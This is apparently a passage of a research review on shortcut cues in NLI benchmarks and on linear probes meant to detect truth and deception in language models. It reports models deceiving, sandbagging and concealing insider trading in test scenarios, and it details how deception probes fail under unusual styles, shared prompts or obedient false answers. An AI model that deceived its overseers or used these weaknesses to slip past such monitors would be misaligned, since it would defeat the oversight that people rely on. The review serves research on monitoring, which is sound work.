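Models answer from memory when the evidence is missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages from BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical texts, and six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording did not reveal the answers. The models most likely drew on biomedical knowledge from training. Researchers would have to supply passages that contradict this knowledge to find out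 whether the models would ignore them too.

### The logic of HANS applied to other cues

Yuan and colleagues also tested cues that HANS leaves out by adding irrelevant text to MNLI pairs. When they appended a truism such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. This suggests that GPT-4 treats negation as a sign of contradiction, as older NLI models did. But the altered sentences are very odd, and without a human comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to negation.

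*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) is about correlations between sentence patterns and subject areas. For example, if most questions of the form "Where is X located?" in a model's training data were about geography, the model might treat the pattern as a sign that a question is about geography. A diagnostic set could test for this by using the same pattern with words from another field.

Tests of metaphor often have high word overlap because their makers write a hypothesis by replacing one metaphorical word, changing "She devoured the novel" to "She eagerly read the novel", for example. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) had a language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. The average accuracy of the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, over five datasets fell from 92.1% to 85.9%, although it should have risen if metaphors were the main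 difficulty.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length affect the models more than metaphor does. Their results on each dataset only partly support this. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points on one dataset built by word replacement and by 1.8 points on the one with naturally occurring sentences, as their explanation predicts. But it fell by only 0.8 points on another dataset built by word replacement. The researchers also kept the original labels after rewriting, so if a paraphrase changed the meaning, a model's correct answer could be marked wrong.

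Makers of new datasets now try to remove the overlap cue from the start. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, built a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures in three steps:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote premises and hypotheses under rules that forbade high overlap in entailed pairs, simple negation in contradictions and large differences in length.
2. A classifier that saw only which words occurred, and an NLI model called DeBERTa-v3, tried to solve each pair. The researchers rejected pairs that either one got right.
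3. GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected pairs under stricter rules, and the two filters tested them again, for four rounds in all. Only 2% of 23,712 pairs passed the first round.

The researchers used a baseline that uses only word overlap to measure how much of the cue remained. Its F-score was 57.0 on unfiltered pairs, 54.1 on the "normal" set of pairs that passed the filter without rewriting, and 39.7 on the "hard" set of rewritten pairs. Filtering alone therefore barely weakened the cue, while rewriting removed much of it.

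In the regional languages, 17 models averaged an F-score of 81.9 on the normal set and 70.3 on the hard set. Less overlap may explain some of this drop, but the hard pairs also require more cultural knowledge. Chomphooyod and colleagues noticed that chain-of-thought prompts often made models look for matching keywords and answer "neutral" when they found none. This error is the reverse of the one HANS tests for, and it resembles BERT's failures on entailed SNLI pairs with few shared words.

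### Can a public test from 2019 still measure anything?

HANS and its templates have been on the web for years, so a model may have trained on the pairs, on similar pairs from the same templates, or on papers that explain how the test works. A high score could come from the correct rule, from memorised answers or from familiarity with the test's thirty or so constructions. BERT, for example, reached 100% on non-entailed pairs after training on HANS-like pairs, but did much worse on constructions missing from that training. A low score is easier to interpret, because exposure to the test should only have raised it.

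There is little evidence on whether particular models were trained on HANS. Madaan and colleagues searched the pretraining data of two models they had trained themselves for any sequence of eight tokens from the test pairs, and found few or none from HANS. The search did not cover other companies' data. It could also miss copies in which the premise and hypothesis are not adjacent, because many HANS sentences are shorter than eight tokens, and it cannot detect new sentences from the same templates. Mueller and colleagues mention that, according to Google's chatbot Bard, its training data included datasets like HANS, but chatbots' accounts of their own training are unreliable.

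In Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot test, GPT-4 rejected all of the non-entailed overlap pairs but only 74% of the subsequence pairs. If it had memorised HANS, it should have done well on both, since both sets come from the same files. Familiarity with the simplest examples, such as swapped subjects and objects, could still have raised its score on the overlap pairs.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested directly whether earlier exposure to the premises in MNLI and ANLI matters. They searched a public pretraining corpus for the premises and compared how much accuracy models lost on those that appeared in it with how much they lost on the rest. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, where chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions. Their new test items allow a stronger test because models cannot have memorised them.

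The same approach would work for HANS. Researchers could write new pairs that have full word overlap but use constructions and vocabulary missing from the original templates, then compare a model's scores on the old and new pairs for each label. If the two sets were equally hard for people, a model that had learned only the templates would do much worse on the new non-entailed pairs.

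## Do probes for truth and deception make the same mistake?

Language models sometimes make false statements about subjects they answer correctly in other contexts. Their answers alone do not reveal this, so researchers would like to detect it from the models' internal states. A truth probe learns from statements labelled true or false, and a deception probe from responses labelled honest or deceptive. The two labels can differ. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

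Both labels tend to go with something simpler, much as "subject" goes with "first noun". These invented statements show how:

| Statement | True? | Do the two places belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

If the training data contain only sentences like the first two, a probe can reach a perfect score by detecting which names belong together. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list other properties a probe could detect instead of truth, such as being commonly believed or written in the style of Wikipedia. They doubt that better datasets can rule out all of these, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is fairly clear.

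### Statements with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published in 2023. They trained small neural networks on vectors from Meta's LLaMA 30b for statements about several topics. They tested the networks first on a topic left out of training, then on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three layers.

| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, after training on the topic's ordinary statements and the other topic's negations |
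|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes had looked general when tested on a new topic, but adding "not" brought most of them below chance. A probe that ignored "not" completely would get only about 18% of the negated facts right, so these probes did respond to negation in some way, though incorrectly.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, using the loss

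(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second if one of them is close to 0. A probe that recognises true statements has a low loss, but so does one that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. On LLaMA's last layer, the probe gave ordinary statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and its accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had included a step to keep the probe from using this difference in wording, but it did not work on these sentences.

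### Truth or likelihood?

The strongest evidence for truth probes comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), whose datasets were designed with surface cues in mind. In its statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the largest Llama 2 model gave to the text. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. A probe trained on both sets cannot rely on likelihood alone.

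They also trained a control probe on text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. This probe did well on statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two were negatively correlated. Truth probes generalised much better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

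That result rules out topic and sentence pattern as the cue, but a probe that tracked likelihood would also do well on those test statements. Negated statements are a better test, and when Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the training data, probes did clearly better on them.

Marks and Tegmark also changed the model's internal vectors to see whether it would judge false statements to be true. Shifting the vectors along the direction from a probe trained on city statements and their negations moved the 13-billion-parameter model's judgement of false statements 85% of the way to its judgement of true ones. The direction from the control probe moved it 70% of the way, though that probe classified truth poorly, and they could not explain this result. The intervention therefore separates truth from likelihood less cleanly than the accuracy scores do.

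The failure on negation depended on the model and the training data, so it is no longer a good reason to think that truth probes in general cannot work. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements can generalise to logical transformations of them, although not every model has a consistent direction for truth. Training could plausibly produce such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements occur near other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the text that followed. But Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so their probes may still track what people commonly believe.

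### Detecting the instruction to lie

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published some of the best-known deception probes in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how one of them works:

1. Write two system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive person.
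2. Place the same factual statement after both prompts as the model's response.
3. Train a linear probe on the vectors of the response's tokens to predict which prompt came first. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

The usual measure for such probes is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation), which is impressive transfer from such simple training data. But it also flagged some completely honest responses as deceptive, and later work found that it often flagged fiction.

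Natarajan and colleagues tested the same design on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model than the one used for the earlier scores. The average AUROC was 0.689, ranging from 0.984 on a game in which the model had to lie to 0.374 on questions where it was under pressure to contradict known facts. They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive, but the result fits equally well with probes that detect particular instructions.

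Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, came closer to separating lying from being instructed to lie. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the Gemma 3 models had answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. A probe that detected lies should have given these examples low scores, but for the largest model, its AUROC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it had not. Kumar notes that the probe could be detecting either an intention to lie or the prompt. The results of *Rift* (2026) are similarly ambiguous. Its probes transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history, but all the lies came from one template, so the probes may have learned the template rather than deception.

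Kumar's probes also fell to chance on the largest model when responses were in unusual styles, such as a pirate's. Training the probes on four such styles raised their average AUROC on four others to 0.983. More varied data can evidently solve the style problem, but the system prompt still revealed the label in every style.

### True and false answers after the same prompt

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to remove that cue. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They tested probes first with each answer after its own prompt, then with both answers after the character's prompt.

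They also built three sets in which the true answer conflicts with a cue that usually accompanies truth. In the likelihood set, earlier examples make the false answer more probable. In the belief set, the model plays a character who privately believes the false answer. In the compliance set, only the false answer follows an instruction. For example, if a question asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for five of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

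| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood set | Belief set | Compliance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play stories (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
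| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With different prompts, all six probes look good, but the other columns show large differences between them. All five earlier probes usually rated the obedient false answer as more truthful than the disobedient true one. In their training data, the honest answers had mostly been obedient too.

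The new probe is a plain linear classifier trained on true and false statements, their negations, and yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. These questions contradict the cue during training, as did the HANS-like pairs that researchers added to MNLI, so the probe's perfect scores on the three sets are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 after the characters' prompts is better evidence because no such characters appeared in its training data, although the true answer goes against the prompt there too.

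There are probably more cues to find. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three sets but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt. The scores also depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. Someone who thinks an actor playing a flat-earther is not lying would draw different conclusions from the same numbers.

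### Which directions carry over to new settings?

A probe that fails on new data may have learned the wrong feature even though a better one was available. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. They also trained probes on small selections from the first 100 principal components of the role-play vectors, which are the directions along which those vectors vary most. In one method, they added whichever component most improved the score on labelled examples from the new setting. In another, they had a language model read the role-play examples at both ends of each component and rate how well the contrast would generalise.

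| Test set | All directions | Chosen by a language model | Chosen using labels from the new setting | Trained on the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (report) | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

With only 8 to 15 components, a probe performed almost as well as one trained on the new setting, even though its weights still came only from role-play. Using the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily did not have this effect. Usable information was present, so the ordinary probe failed mostly because of what it had learned to rely on.

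The fourth column is an upper limit because its selection used answers from the new setting. The language model made its selection without those answers, and closed 78% of the gap to that limit on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. On the other insider trading set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. These results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset.

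Training the whole model as a detector does not avoid the problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify their own responses as lies or truths. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Combining more datasets did not help. Similarity in wording and task predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies. Noisy labels may also have contributed, since a check by GPT-5 had changed about a quarter of the labels.

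### Requests with misleading words

The test closest to HANS concerns neither truth nor lies. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, asked whether a model's internal states show what a user's request requires before the model starts to answer. They gave each request three labels:

- Source: whether the request needs information from outside, such as a current price.
- Transformation: whether it needs calculation or comparison, or just a fact.
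- World effect: whether it changes something, such as making a booking, or only asks for information.

They trained a linear probe for each label on 1,600 requests, using the vector of the last token before the answer. They used separate data to choose the best layer for each label. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right on 94.0% of the 920 ordinary test requests.

For comparison, they trained three classifiers on the same requests and labels but without the model's internal states. One used counts of words and word pairs, and another also counted short strings of letters. The third used sentence vectors from E5, a separate text encoder. These classifiers got all three labels right in 83% to 86% of cases, so most of the probes' success on ordinary requests didn't require access to Llama's internal states.

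GPT-5 then wrote requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer for one label. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the question needs live data, but the answer is in the request. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the requests without seeing the intended labels, and Choo and colleagues fixed the final set of 220 before testing any classifier on it. The table shows accuracy on the label that each request was meant to disguise.

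| Classifier | Source (77) | Transformation (70) | World effect (73) | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 61.0% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 61.8% |
| With strings of letters | 64.9% | 44.3% | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 55.8% | 55.7% | 75.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B probes | 72.7% | 67.1% | 97.3% | 79.1% |

A probe should be compared with a text-only baseline because a model's vectors also carry information about the words. If a classifier given only the text does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed anything further. The hypothesis-only test of NLI datasets relies on the same reasoning. Here the probes classified 174 requests correctly and the baselines 136 or 137, a difference too large to be due to chance.

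The lead is less certain for the individual labels. The probe got only six more requests right than the best baseline on source and eight more on transformation, which could be luck with so few requests. Only the lead on world effect is clear by itself. But Choo and colleagues assigned that label strictly by the verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as asking for information even if the user means to book one. A probe that recognises verbs such as "book" and "delete" could do well on that label without representing anything more abstract.

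The probes were 97.3% accurate on ordinary requests for both source and transformation, but on requests with misleading words their accuracy was about 25 points lower for source and 30 points lower for transformation. Either the probes partly relied on the same cues as the baselines, or these requests are harder for other reasons. Testing people on the same requests would help to decide between these explanations. The cues were also weaker than those in HANS. A classifier that always followed them would have scored 0%, whereas the text-only classifiers scored 62%, above the 50% expected from guessing.

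A probe could beat these baselines and still rely on a subtler cue in the text. A stronger text classifier, fine-tuned on the same 1,600 requests, would be a harder baseline to beat. An even more informative test would use pairs of requests with the same words but different labels, such as "Don't book the room, just check the price" and "Don't just check the price, book the room". A classifier that only counts single words would get exactly half of these requests right.

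Choo and colleagues also gave the models four examples and asked them to name the labels themselves. Llama got all three labels right for 68.0% of the ordinary requests, 26 percentage points below its probes. Choo and colleagues conclude that models hold this information without reliably expressing it. However, the probes had learned the labelling rules from 1,600 examples, so part of the gap may be due to the extra examples. Only an intervention could show whether the models use the information to choose tools.
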